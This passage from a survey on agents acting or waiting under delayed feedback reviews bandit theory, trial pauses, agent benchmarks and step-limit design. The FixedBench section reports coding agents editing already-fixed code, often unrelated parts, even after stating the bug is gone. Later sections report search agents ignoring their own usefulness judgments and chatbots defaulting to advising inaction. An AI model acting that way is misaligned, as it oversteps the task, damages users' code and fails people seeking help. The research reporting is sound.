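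One result is rarely enough to decide on, so the agent also has to choose how many trials to start before it waits. *Batched Pandora's Box* (Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues, 2026) studies a search where the agent pays to open boxes, sees all the results of a batch together, and can stop at any time with the best prize it has found. In the paper's example, starting a batch costs 10 and each box costs 1 more. Box A has a 10 percent chance of containing 100, and box B always contains 9. Opening A alone loses 1 on average and opening B alone loses 2, so an agent that considers one box at a time would never start. Opening both together gains 6.1 on average. Choosing the best batches is NP-hard in general, but a set of batches fixed in advance can earn at least half as much as the best plan that adapts each batch to earlier results.

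The wait action is also related to an older problem in bandit theory, choosing between an unknown option and one whose average payoff is known. When results are immediate, an agent that switches to the known option learns nothing more about the other, so it has no reason to switch back. It only needs to decide when to stop trying the unknown option. *The Two-Armed Bandit with Delayed Responses* (Eick, 1988) showed that when results are delayed, they can still arrive after the agent has switched, and good ones can give it a reason to switch back. The best choice therefore depends on how many results are outstanding. *One-armed bandit models with continuous and delayed responses* (Wang and Bickis, 2003) found that the simpler stopping rule applies again once every observation of the unknown option is complete.

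Cancer researchers use a wait action of this kind. Some trials stop recruiting after an early stage until there are enough results to decide whether to continue. Hu, Freidlin and Korn (2024), in *Accrual Suspensions in Seamless Phase II/III Trials*, looked at seven completed trials with such a pause. One trial paused for 11 months after 159 patients and then ended because the treatment had not done well enough. They estimate that the pause kept about 73 more patients from joining. Four of the seven trials ended after the pause, and the treatments in the other three failed later.

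But every pause lasted 3 to 20 months longer than planned. The researchers had planned to end each pause once a set number of patients had got worse, which took longer than they expected. Hu and colleagues recommend also setting a fixed date on which to decide with whatever results are in. For a trial that paused for 32 months instead of 12, an 18-month limit would have given an answer 14 months earlier. But it would have lowered the chance of recognising an effective treatment from 93 to 86 percent, and raised the chance of continuing with a useless one from 15 to 22 percent.

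Researchers looking for a safe dose have to decide whether to treat the next patient while earlier ones may still develop side effects. Ignoring the missing results can lead to harmful doses, but waiting for all of them is slow. Yin, Mander and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, reconstructed a pancreatic cancer trial that used partial results, such as a patient having gone several weeks without side effects. It took 75 weeks, compared with 162 if it had waited for complete results. *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions* describes a compromise that a designer could copy for an agent, in which recruitment continues while results are outstanding but pauses if more than half of the patients on the current dose have no result yet.

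### Not giving up on a slow option

An agent in a bandit problem needs a different kind of patience, which is to keep an option in contention while its results are late. Suppose 10 percent of the people who see one advertisement eventually buy, but half of those buyers take more than a week. For another advertisement, 6 percent buy, all within a day. After a week, only 5 percent have bought from the first advertisement, so it looks worse even though it is better. The agent can't tell the customers who will buy later from those who never will, because it has received nothing from either group.

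Manegueu, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays*, deal with this by adding a second bonus to each option's score, to allow for sales that may still come. Their algorithm, PatientBandits, assumes that the share of results still missing after m rounds is at most 1/m^α, and it must be given α. A smaller α means longer delays. In the long run, regret grows no faster than it would without delay, apart from a constant factor, but very long delays can add considerable regret before then. If α is 0.25, a tenth of the results may still be missing after 10,000 rounds, and the worst-case regret over n rounds grows with n^0.75 instead of √n. They proved that no algorithm can avoid this.

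At some point, the agent has to stop expecting a result. Vernade, Carpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback*, use a cut-off after which the agent counts a missing sale as no sale. A short cut-off discards data, and a long one makes the agent keep more records and stay uncertain for longer. They suggest twice the average delay, which keeps at least half of the results. This assumes that results take equally long to arrive for every option. With a cut-off of one week, an agent comparing the two advertisements would permanently choose the worse one.

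Early results can also be misleading when good and bad ones take different times to arrive. Lancewicki and colleagues give the example of an online advertisement. A click registers immediately, but the absence of a click registers only once the user has left or enough time has passed, so early results overstate the click rate. If successes take longer to register than failures, early results understate the success rate. The error can go in opposite directions for different options.

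To be safe, an agent has to consider that an option's missing results might all be successes or all be failures. If a tenth of the results are missing, the average could be off by as much as 0.1, enough to hide the gap in the sign-up example. In the bounds for delays that are unrelated to payoffs, the added regret depends on the median delay, so a few extremely late results do little harm. If delays are related to payoffs and the smallest gap is 0.1, the added regret depends instead on a later point, the time by which 97.5 percent of the results are in.

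In many tasks, a result for one option is also evidence about others. In a linear bandit, each option has n features, such as the length and colour of an advertisement, and its average payoff is a weighted sum of them. In *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026) proved that delay adds regret in proportion to the longest average delay of any option, regardless of the number of features. If delays depend on payoffs, however, the added regret is √n times as high, or 10 times for 100 features, and no algorithm can do much better. An agent that generalises from one option to another therefore has more reason to find out whether bad results arrive sooner than good ones.

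Han (2026), in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, gives an algorithm that can find the best option even if its results never arrive. The algorithm counts every missing payoff as 1, the highest possible. An option with no results therefore keeps a perfect score, and the agent finds the best option by ruling out the others as their failures come in and lower their scores. The agent keeps choosing throughout. It spreads its choices evenly over all options close to the lead so that their delays run at the same time, which Han calls shared waiting.

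In one set of simulations, Han varied the number of options from 2 to 64. Shared waiting gave the lowest regret when there were at least 16 options and results from the poor ones took 2,048 rounds to arrive. An algorithm that always picked the current leader had 1.5 to 2.7 times as much regret in those cases. With no delays, shared waiting had about four times as much regret as the simpler algorithm.

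Han also proved that learning is sometimes impossible. Suppose 90 percent of the results arrive for each of two options, and these look the same. The other 10 percent never arrive, and are all successes for one option and all failures for the other. The options' success rates differ by 0.1, but waiting longer will never show which option is better.

### Actions that change what comes next

All of these results assume that an action doesn't affect later payoffs. For example, one visitor's decision to sign up doesn't depend on which page the last visitor saw. The method in *Multi-Armed Bandit Problems with Delayed Feedback* (Guha, Munagala and Pál, 2010) explicitly relies on this assumption. It makes a separate plan for each option, which specifies when to try the option, wait for a result or quit. While the agent waits for one option's result, it can try another option. The method also moves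 some trials earlier and sets their results aside until the plan calls for them. This is harmless only because a trial's outcome doesn't depend on when the agent runs it or what else the agent has done.

Ordering servers breaks this assumption. The queue method repeats its choice until a result arrives, so an agent that treated "order 8 servers" as a bandit option would end up with the 32 servers from the last section. Each repeated choice on the sign-up page loses at most the gap, but repeated server orders add up in the same system, and each one makes the next less useful. The bounds for an adversary don't help either, because they compare the agent with a fixed option under the payoffs that occurred and don't account for the different payoffs that other actions would have led to.

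A designer can check which case applies by asking whether the pending action changes the value of the next one. A pending order of servers changes the value of a second order, so the agent has to subtract what is on the way or wait. It doesn't change the value of work on a second, unrelated website, so the agent should do that work during the four minutes. Sometimes a designer can remove the dependence. For example, five settings tried in succession on one machine interfere with each other. Trying each on a separate machine turns the task into a bandit problem and lets all five delays run at once.

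An agent has to allow for missing results whether or not this assumption holds. If it has sent ten requests and received only two replies, both refusals, it knows the outcome of only those two. Whether it should give up on the other eight depends on how long an acceptance usually takes.

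## Testing whether an agent acts too readily

Once a designer has worked out when an agent should wait, the next step is to test whether it does. The test needs cases where the agent should act as well as cases where it should wait. Otherwise, a program that never acts would get a perfect score.

Suppose a designer tests four server agents on 100 cases where the servers on order already cover the shortage, and 100 where they don't:

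| Agent | Orders more when it shouldn't | Orders more when it should | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 100 | 95 of 100 | Hardly any |
| B | 60 of 100 | 98 of 100 | Action bias |
| C | 2 of 100 | 40 of 100 | Passivity |
| D | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | Cannot tell the cases apart |

B and C both respond to the difference between the cases, but B orders on too little evidence and C needs too much. Telling B to be more careful might make it behave much like A. The same instruction wouldn't help D, which would just order less often in both columns. On the first column alone, B and D look about equally bad and C looks best. Liu and colleagues build the AgentAbstain tasks in pairs that differ in a single detail, so that the agent should carry out one version and decline the other.

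### Bugs that are already fixed

Bug reports go out of date when someone fixes the problem but nobody closes the report. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, tested what coding agents do with such reports. Their test set, FixedBench, has 200 real bug reports from open-source Python software. They applied the correct fix to each program, then gave the agent the report as if the bug were still there. Any change to the code counts as a mistake, except adding tests or editing comments.

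The five models tested made needless changes in 35 to 65 percent of cases. The conditions were favourable because the agents could run the software and its change history showed the fix as the latest entry. When the researchers removed the history and left the agents to install the software themselves, needless changes rose from 35 to 50 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 39.5 to 47.5 percent for GPT-5.4 mini. Giving the agents a ready-made test for the bug, which the fixed software passed, lowered the rates only to 27 and 30 percent respectively.

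The wording of the instructions made a bigger difference. The researchers tried four versions with these two models:

| Instructions | Needless changes, Sonnet 4.6 | Needless changes, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to deal with this report | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it, or report that it is gone and change nothing | 19.5% | 11.5% |

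Telling the agents to reproduce the bug didn't help, even though an agent that tries will find that it can't. To see why, Gloaguen and colleagues had another language model go through the logs of Sonnet 4.6. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 stated in 68 percent of runs that the bug was already gone. Telling it to reproduce the bug raised this to 79.5 percent, but it changed the code just as often. Adding the option to change nothing hardly affected how often it noticed that the bug was gone (81 percent), but cut the needless changes by almost half.

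So the agent often changed something even after concluding that there was nothing to fix. Of the runs with needless changes under the plain bug report, about a quarter contained a clear statement that the bug was gone. In 87 percent of them the agent fixed something other than the reported problem, and in 47 percent it made a change that didn't affect the program's behavior. These figures are approximate. When the researchers compared the log reader's labels with their own for 50 runs, about a fifth of the labels it assigned were wrong, and it missed a quarter of those it should have assigned.

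More reasoning didn't help much either. At four increasing levels of reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 61.5, 63.3, 64.3 and 65.8 percent of cases, but each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points. In the main experiment, the same model at its highest setting scored 60.5 percent, lower than all four.

The instructions that worked best on fixed code had a cost, which shows up in another part of the study. For 150 bug reports, the researchers had a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, attempt a fix and kept the attempts that failed. They then gave the half-fixed programs to the two stronger agents, which now needed to change the code:

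| Agent and instructions | Changed code that was already correct | Changed code that was still broken |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, bug report alone | 35.0% | 29.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6, with the option to change nothing | 19.5% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report alone | 39.5% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, with the option to change nothing | 11.5% | 6.4% |

In every row, the agent changed correct code at least as often as broken code, which matches the pattern of agent D. Adding the option to change nothing lowered both columns, as it would for D. The agents repaired the half-fixed programs in only 3 to 9 percent of cases.

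The comparison is not quite fair to the agents, because the 150 bugs were ones that a weaker model had failed to fix and so were harder than average. Even without a half-fix in the code, Sonnet 4.6 solved only 27 percent of them, compared with 72 percent of the full set. On untouched programs, both agents solved about as many bugs with the option to change nothing as without it. They could tell an untouched bug from a finished repair, but they seem to have had trouble telling a failed repair from a successful one.

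An agent that manages servers can also learn to do nothing whenever more machines are on order. An agent that follows this rule will pass every test in which the order is large enough, but it will also wait when traffic has doubled since the order or the new machines have failed to start. Designers therefore need test cases where someone has already acted but not done enough.

Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that the needless changes come from training. Coding models learn by reinforcement on tasks that nearly always require a change, so training rarely penalizes an agent for always editing something. This is plausible, but they didn't train a model to test it. They also suggest that the agent may accept the bug report's premise, much as chatbots agree with a user's mistaken belief. Both explanations fit the effect of the instructions. Someone could distinguish between them by training two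 copies of a model, one with some already-fixed bugs among its tasks, and comparing the copies on fixed and half-fixed code.

### Searching a source that has stopped working

An agent whose search tool keeps returning nothing useful has to decide whether to try again or give up. This resembles the decision about a late reply, because one bad result is little reason to give up, but the reason gets stronger with each further one. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven language-model agents handle repeated useless search results.

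The agents had to answer questions that required two facts from a small collection of articles. They could take up to eight actions per question, including the final answer. The researchers made the search tool fail by having it return an unrelated article. In some runs it always failed, in others it recovered after one to three failures, and in others it worked at first and then began to fail. An agent that always gave up quickly would therefore miss questions it could have answered, and one that never gave up would waste its actions.

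After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy whether the result had been useful. The original agent never saw the question, so it couldn't affect what the agent did next. Where the researchers recorded the answers, the agents correctly called 97 to 100 percent of the failing tool's results useless, and most of the models usually recognised a useful article when they first saw one.

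The agents' actions didn't match these judgments. After calling five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents gave an answer on at most 7 percent of questions. The rest of the time they kept searching until they ran out of actions, which counted as a wrong answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this on 282 of 284 questions. When the researchers forced it to answer after the fifth useless result, it got 114 of the 284 right from memory.

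The agents might have kept searching because they expected it to improve their chances of success. Zhang and colleagues asked three of the smaller models to estimate those chances if they continued and if they answered immediately. One model overestimated the value of continuing, and another the value of answering. Llama-3.1-8B reported that answering immediately was the better choice at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them.

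An agent may also stop at the right moment for the wrong reason, for example because it always stops at the sixth step. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared agents at the same step:

Δ is the share that answer when every result so far was useless, minus the share that answer when the latest results were useless but an earlier one was useful.

Δ is positive for an agent that stops because of bad results and zero for one that stops based on the step count. For the four open models, Δ was between −0.11 and −0.02, so a longer run of useless results didn't make them more likely to stop.

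The researchers then tried various changes to the prompt:

- Telling the agents that they could answer from memory made Qwen3-8B stop too early. When the tool recovered after three failures, it had already answered on 55 percent of questions before seeing a single real result.

- Telling the agents that they had eight actions made the three smaller models answer, mostly on the last one. With sixteen actions, they moved their answers to the sixteenth and made roughly twice as many searches, without getting more questions right.

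- Writing out the rule "stop after five useless results in a row" worked partly for two of the four open models and not at all for the others.

- Showing the agents a running count of their own "useless" verdicts didn't make them stop on it.

- Letting Qwen3-32B reason at length before each action raised its answers on a failing tool from 11 to 97 percent of questions. But it also answered before any real result on 47 percent of questions where the tool recovered after two failures.

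A rule enforced by the surrounding software did work. After five useless verdicts in a row, the software blocked the search tool and allowed the agent only to answer. Average success across all conditions rose by 3 to 10 percentage points for the open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, and doubling the number of allowed actions no longer changed when they stopped. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that based its stopping partly on the evidence without help, but it still ran out of actions on 45 percent of the questions where the rule would have blocked further searches.

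The fixed rule has the same weakness as a fixed pause. When the researchers set the tool to recover after exactly five failures, the rule made the agent give up just before the results improved. Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 41 to 20 percent, and Qwen3-32B's from 43 to 29 percent. The right number of attempts depends on how long the tool usually takes to recover.

Success rates alone would have hidden much of this. With eight actions, agents that answered at the deadline did about as well as those under the enforced rule, and Qwen2.5-7B did better. The difference appeared only when the deadline moved. An agent could also do well on other tests that allow a fixed number of searches by timing its answer to the number of searches left. Zhang and colleagues name one such test, *Agentic Abstention* by Luo, Wen and Wang (2026), which measures whether agents stop acting when they should.

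Zhang and colleagues wrote down their predictions before the main runs but did not deposit them with an independent registry. They also defined Δ only after seeing earlier results on the same questions. To make up for this, they repeated the main comparisons on 300 new questions with the measure fixed in advance, and all nineteen tests came out as predicted.

The experiment shows agents repeating an action after recognising that it doesn't work. A server agent could make the same mistake by waiting, if it kept checking for machines it had already concluded would never start. It would be a stretch to call this mistake action bias. Giving an answer is also an action, and the basic prompt mentioned neither the limit on actions nor the penalty for not answering, so the agents may have seen no downside to searching again.

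### Taking a smaller reward early

In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on a version of the marshmallow experiment, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. They ran it 19,200 times. At each of about twenty steps, the agent received a message saying how many minutes had passed and had to reply "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating earned 1 point and ended the run, while waiting to the end earned 2.

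The agents ate early in 24.1 percent of runs, about half of them at the first decision. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports a rate of 17.6 percent in a larger experiment with 84,540 runs and eight models. The data sets probably overlap, since the same three researchers used the same Gemini model in both experiments and report exactly 15 invalid runs each time. The larger experiment therefore doesn't independently confirm the smaller one.

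In half of the conditions, the agents could see what other agents had recently done. With Gemini alone, this made eating early slightly more likely, but the share of agents that waited to the end was nearly the same (75.4 percent with others in view and 76.3 percent without). Across all eight models, seeing others did not change how often agents ate early, only the reasons they gave. Of the agents that ate early and could see others, 5 percent cited what the others were doing.

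The role assigned in the prompt had a much larger effect. Manakina and colleagues told some agents to play a child, an adult or an elderly person, and to crave sweets, like them or feel neutral about them. In the larger experiment, the odds that an agent playing a child would eat in any given minute were almost nine times those of an agent playing an adult. When the researchers removed both the age and the craving, nearly all agents waited to the end. An agent told to play a child who craves sweets may simply be following its role when it eats the marshmallow, so the overall rates are weak evidence of how an agent without a role would behave.

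In both experiments, some agents also had to ask themselves questions before deciding. This didn't make them more patient. In the smaller experiment, their odds of eating in a given minute were 42 percent higher than those of agents that could choose whether to ask questions. In the larger one, their odds were 10 percent higher.

Eating early is a sign of impatience, which is a different fault from action bias. An impatient agent puts too little value on later rewards. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) measures impatience as the yearly interest rate that best explains a model's choices between earlier and later payments. An agent indifferent between $100 now and $110 in a year has a rate of 10 percent. But a server agent can give full weight to next month's bill and still order twice because it overlooked the first order, and changing how it values the future would not fix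 that mistake.

The marshmallow experiment also doesn't test whether an agent will wait for information. The agent knows both rewards from the beginning, and no message during the twenty minutes can change which is better.

### Comparing agents with people

People also act when they would do better to stay still. *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* (Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues, 2007) found that goalkeepers dived to one side on about 94 percent of 286 penalty kicks, although staying in the middle would have given them the best chance of a save. That advantage might disappear if goalkeepers stayed in the middle more often, because kickers would aim for the corners. The researchers' explanation for the diving is that it is what goalkeepers normally do, so letting in a goal feels worse after standing still. This resembles the explanation for coding agents, whose usual job is to change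 code.

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared language models with people in a number game and found that the models changed their numbers more. Each player submits a number, and the group tries to make the sum match a secret total. The players can't talk or see each other's numbers. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low, and in some games by how much.

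The task is difficult because every player corrects the same error. If a group of three is 12 short and each player adds 12, the group ends up 24 over. Some players have to hold back, or everyone has to correct only part of the error. This resembles the problem with servers on order, because each player has to allow for corrections that are already under way but that they can't see.

Maini and colleagues compared groups of 2 to 17 language models with earlier data from human groups of the same sizes. When players knew the size of the error, human groups corrected an average of about 77 percent of it in the next round, and model groups about 139 percent. A human group that was 100 short would typically still be 23 short after the next round, while a model group would overshoot by 39. People also changed their numbers less as the group got closer to the total, while the models kept changing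 theirs. In large groups, 19 percent of people kept the same number for a whole game, but none of the models ever did.

In groups of two or three, people needed 9.3 rounds on average when they knew only the direction of the error, and 4.3 when they also knew its size. The models were faster than people when they knew only the direction, but slower when they also knew the size. Knowing the exact size seems to have led each model to try to correct the whole error itself.

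These were older models, such as Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and newer ones may behave differently. Maini and colleagues also successfully trained a small model to keep its number more often. However, they gave no reward for changing a number, even when a change would have helped, so a model trained this way may learn to keep its number without learning when it should.

Chatbots lean the opposite way, toward inaction, when they give moral advice. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes experiments in which Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave 285 people and four language models the same dilemmas, including whether to report wrongdoing at work. The models recommended inaction more often than the human participants did, even when acting would have helped more people. They also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

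To examine the effect of training, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1, a kind of comparison that FixedBench lacks. The version with extra training as a chatbot favoured inaction. The version without it did not, and neither did one trained on the results of psychology experiments. This suggests that chatbot training caused the preference, at least for that model.

### What kind of bias this is

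Language models are better described as overusing a default response than as simply preferring action to inaction. If they simply preferred action, chatbots wouldn't advise people to leave things as they are. The default depends on a model's training and instructions, and the model follows it too often, even when it has identified the response as pointless. A coding agent's default is to edit, and a search agent's is to search again.

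In *To Call or Not to Call*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked for such a default inside the models. They used a test in which some questions require a tool and others don't. Six models did well when they needed a tool and much worse when they didn't, and got 55 to 70 percent right overall. The researchers also measured how strongly the internal features for "call a tool" and "don't call" were active. When both were equally active, the models were still more likely to call. Agent B has the same fault, a constant push towards acting. A designer can offset it by pushing the other way, but the agent will then also skip some calls it should have made.

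An agent may also cling to what it has already done. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) describes a test for this in search agents, which keeps the task and the search results the same and changes only whether the model appears to have made the earlier search itself. Any difference in its next step then comes from commitment to its own past action. Zhang and colleagues say the paper attributes useless browsing to distorted judgment, but in their own experiments the agents judged the results correctly and then ignored those judgments. Such an agent may only need software that carries out its conclusions, rather than better judgment.

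These tests don't directly show how agents behave when feedback is late, because almost none of them contains a real delay. In FixedBench, the repair is complete before the agent starts, and the program doesn't change over time. The broken search tool recovers after a certain number of searches, so an agent that paused would gain nothing. In the marshmallow experiment, the minutes are simulated in the text and pass only when the agent replies. The number game comes closest to a real delay, but each round's result arrives before the next round begins.

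A designer can adapt these methods to test a server agent for action bias under delay. The designer gives the agent two cases with the same load reading and history, except that in one an order is already on the way. The agent should wait in that case and order in the other. A third case, in which the pending order is too small, would catch an agent that waits whenever it sees any order. To check the agent's judgment separately from its actions, the designer can ask a copy of the agent whether the pending order will be enough and compare the answer with what the agent does.

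The test also has to vary the delay. If servers take two minutes to appear in some runs and eight in others, an agent that understands the delay will wait longer before its next order in the eight-minute runs. If it waits equally long in both, it is following a habit, even if that habit suits one of the delays. The designer should also change the number of steps the agent may take while keeping the delay the same. An agent that then waits longer is responding to the step limit instead of the servers.

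## Setting step limits, clocks and episode length

The way training episodes end may make an agent act too readily. Designers usually set a step limit because an agent that gets stuck could otherwise run forever at their expense. These limits may reward acting over waiting, depending on when results arrive, how much late rewards count and how much the environment penalizes waiting.

### Results that come too late to count

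Suppose an agent can patch a fault quickly, which earns 1 at step 10, or start a thorough repair and let it run, which earns 10 at step 60. If the episode ends at step 50, the thorough repair earns nothing. More training won't teach the agent to prefer it, because the reward of 10 never appears in the data. With a limit of 70 steps, the thorough repair earns 10, compared with 1 for the patch.

A step limit doesn't reduce the agent's reward if the result arrives before it. If the repair finished at step 49, the agent would still get all 10 points. When the limit comes first, it favours activity over waiting only if some quicker action earns points. Without the patch, working and waiting would both earn zero, so the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

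Ending an episode early can also hide costs that come later. In the server example, new machines take four minutes to arrive, so an order placed two minutes before the end can't help within the episode. If the agent pays when it orders, it learns to stop ordering towards the end. If the bill comes after the episode ends, the late order costs the agent nothing during training, so training doesn't discourage it.

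The discount factor reduces late rewards more gradually. A reward of 10 has the following value to the agent now:

| Discount factor | 10 steps away | 50 steps away | 200 steps away | 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.0 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 0.0004 |
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 8.2 | 3.7 |

With a factor of 0.99, the agent would rather have 2 points immediately than 10 points in 200 steps. With 0.999, it would wait.

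These numbers mean little until the designer says how long a step lasts. With a factor of 0.99, a reward four minutes away keeps 96 percent of its value if the agent takes one step a minute, 79 percent at one step every ten seconds, and 9 percent at one step a second. A designer who makes a simulation more fine-grained and leaves the discount factor alone therefore makes the agent less patient. To keep a share q of a reward that is d steps away, the factor has to be

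γ = q^(1/d).

Keeping 90 percent over 200 steps takes a factor of about 0.9995.

### What the environment charges for a wait

For example, an agent with a limit of 30 steps might be waiting for a job that takes 20 minutes. Each check takes ten seconds, and every check or sleep counts as one step, however long it lasts.

| Way of waiting | Steps needed | Result with 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Check constantly | About 120 | Runs out after 5 minutes |
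| Sleep for 1 minute, check, repeat | 36 | Runs out after 17.5 minutes |
| Sleep for 5 minutes, check, repeat | 8 | Sees the job finish |
| Sleep for 20 minutes, check once | 2 | Sees the job finish |

In this case, contrary to the complaint, the step limit penalises the agent for not waiting. But the agent needs a sleep action that lasts long enough. If it can only check, it never sees the job finish, so it can't learn from training that waiting is rewarded.

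In many simulators, every step is instead a fixed tick of time. With one-minute ticks, the job uses 20 of the 30 steps, leaving ten for everything else. With ten-second ticks, the episode ends after five minutes, before any agent can finish the job. Ticks pass at the same rate when the agent is busy, so this kind of limit penalises every plan whose result comes late, rather than idleness itself.

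A designer can count time and decisions separately. Watson and colleagues give each episode a fixed number of ticks and don't discount rewards. A 15-tick wait uses 15 of those ticks but counts as one decision.

Agents tend to overuse whatever the environment doesn't charge for. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Process*, propose a way of modelling tasks in which time runs in ticks whether or not the agent does anything, and observations can arrive at any tick. In one of their experiments, an agent faced a task with a deadline and chose one of five levels of thinking. More thinking made success likelier but took longer. They trained one agent with the clock running while it thought and another with the clock stopped, then tested both with the clock running:

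| Clock during training | Chose the slowest level | Missed the deadline | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 21.2% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Stopped | 93.6% | 79.0% | 16.1% |

In a chain of tasks, where time lost on one left less for the next, the first agent missed 4 percent of its deadlines and the second missed 89 percent. These agents were choosing how long to think, but waiting that uses up neither time nor steps would probably have a similar effect, because the agent would have no reason to keep its waits short.

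*UltraHorizon* (2025), a set of long exploration tasks for language models, counts the agent's interactions with the environment towards its step limit, but not checking the current state, taking notes or running calculations. This lets an agent check the state before it acts, but in a task with slow results it would also let the agent poll constantly without using any steps.

Requiring a new decision at every tick, as in the marshmallow experiment by Manakina and colleagues, also makes an agent more likely to give in before the wait is over. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of giving in at each decision, it has about an 18 percent chance of giving in at some point over 20 decisions. If it could decide once to wait the full 20 minutes, the chance would be 1 percent.

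An agent is less able to react during a long wait. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, an agent patrolled a set of checkpoints while alarms went off elsewhere. It dealt with 91 percent of the alarms when it could interrupt its current job at any tick, and 52 percent when it had to finish the job first. A server agent that sleeps for 20 minutes and cannot be woken would have the same problem.

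What counts as a step also varies between programs. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SceneActBench*, had Claude Sonnet 5 edit 3D scenes through their own software and through Anthropic's Claude Code, with the same step limits. It scored 39.5 overall with their software and 34.6 with Claude Code. On scenes with moving objects, it scored 49.9 and 27.0, respectively. The two programs group image reading, edits and checks into steps differently, but they also differ in their instructions and how they manage the model's context. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), where agents try to increase a simulated company's cash, agents took far fewer turns per simulated day through Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex than through a minimal program, and did worse. A step limit that lets an agent wait in one program may therefore be too low for waiting in another.

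### Limits the agent cannot see

A step limit also causes trouble if the agent doesn't know how much time is left, as *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2018) explains. Many learning algorithms estimate a state's value as the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. When the task ends, there is no next state, so they count only the reward. If the algorithm treats a time limit as the end of the task, it gives the same state two different values, depending on whether time has run out, which the agent can't observe.

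Suppose a state gives no immediate reward, leads to a state worth 10, and is visited on the last step one time in five. Without discounting, the agent averages four values of 10 and one of 0, and estimates that the first state is worth 8. This is too low when time remains and too high on the last step.

In the paper's simplest example, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1. Jumping puts it in a trap, where it gets a reward of −1 at every later step. In an episode of ten steps, jumping immediately gives a total of −8 and jumping on the last step gives 1. An agent that sees the remaining time can learn to wait nine steps and then jump. Pardo and colleagues conclude that the best option for an agent without a clock is never to jump.

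They describe two remedies, for different kinds of task:

- If the time limit is part of the task, the agent should see the remaining time. A server agent that hands over to a colleague at six o'clock has this kind of limit.

- If the limit exists only to keep training episodes short, the algorithm should estimate what the agent would have earned after the cut. It then uses the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, as at any other step, and drops the second part only when the task itself is over.

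Three agents learned different policies in a small grid world where reaching one corner earns 50 points and reaching the opposite corner earns 20. Each move loses 1 point, standing still has no penalty, and the episode ends after three steps. The ordinary agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time, so it lost points on moves that achieved nothing. The agent that was given the remaining time as an input stood still in those cases. The agent that estimated the value of continuing past the time limit headed for the 50-point corner from every position, which is the best policy when there is no limit.

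The ordinary agent's pointless moves are the clearest evidence that mishandling a step limit can cause useless activity. But a hidden limit can also make an agent passive. When Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot without discounting or a clock, it learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for not falling over.

A limit can also make haste the right choice. In another of their tasks, a car in a slow queue is nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward with a probability of 50 percent per step. Overtaking moves it forward with a probability of 80 percent, but has a 10 percent chance of a crash that ends the episode. Calculating the chance of reaching the exit for two fixed policies gives:

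| Steps allowed | Always stay in the queue | Always overtake |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7% | 34% |
| 18 | 59% | 35% |
| 30 | 99% | 35% |

With 12 steps, driving dangerously is better than driving safely. On a road without a time limit, the same dangerous policy would crash about two times in three. Pardo and colleagues' agent could see the remaining time and learned to adjust how often it overtook. An agent without a clock can only learn one mixture of safe and dangerous moves for each position.

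They also compared agents with and without a clock on 19 simulated robot tasks, most of them 1,000 steps long. The clock improved performance and made training more stable. With a discount factor of 0.99, agents without a clock often kept up at first and then stopped improving, because better agents survive long enough to reach the step limit more often. With a factor of 1, they often failed badly. A designer who raises the discount factor to give delayed rewards more weight therefore also increases the harm from a step limit the agent can't see.

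Agents that estimated the value beyond the cut learned long-lasting behaviour from short training episodes. After training in episodes of 200 steps, the one-legged robot could hop for at least a million steps, or two hours. In a task where the agent pushes a cube to one target after another, training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the agent reached many more targets than one whose algorithm treated the limit as the end of the task.

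However, this remedy relies on good estimates, and Pardo and colleagues note that short episodes from a fixed starting point may never reach some states. This can happen when results are delayed. If every server episode starts with nothing on order and ends after three minutes, the agent never sees a new server arrive and has nothing to base its estimate on. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting point, which for the server agent means starting some episodes with orders already on the way.

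Pardo and colleagues wrote in 2018 that reinforcement learning had largely overlooked the problem. Gymnasium, the successor to the toolkit they used, now reports "terminated" when the task is over and "truncated" when a limit has cut the episode short. It also has a built-in option to add the time to the agent's observations. The learning algorithm still has to treat the two endings differently.

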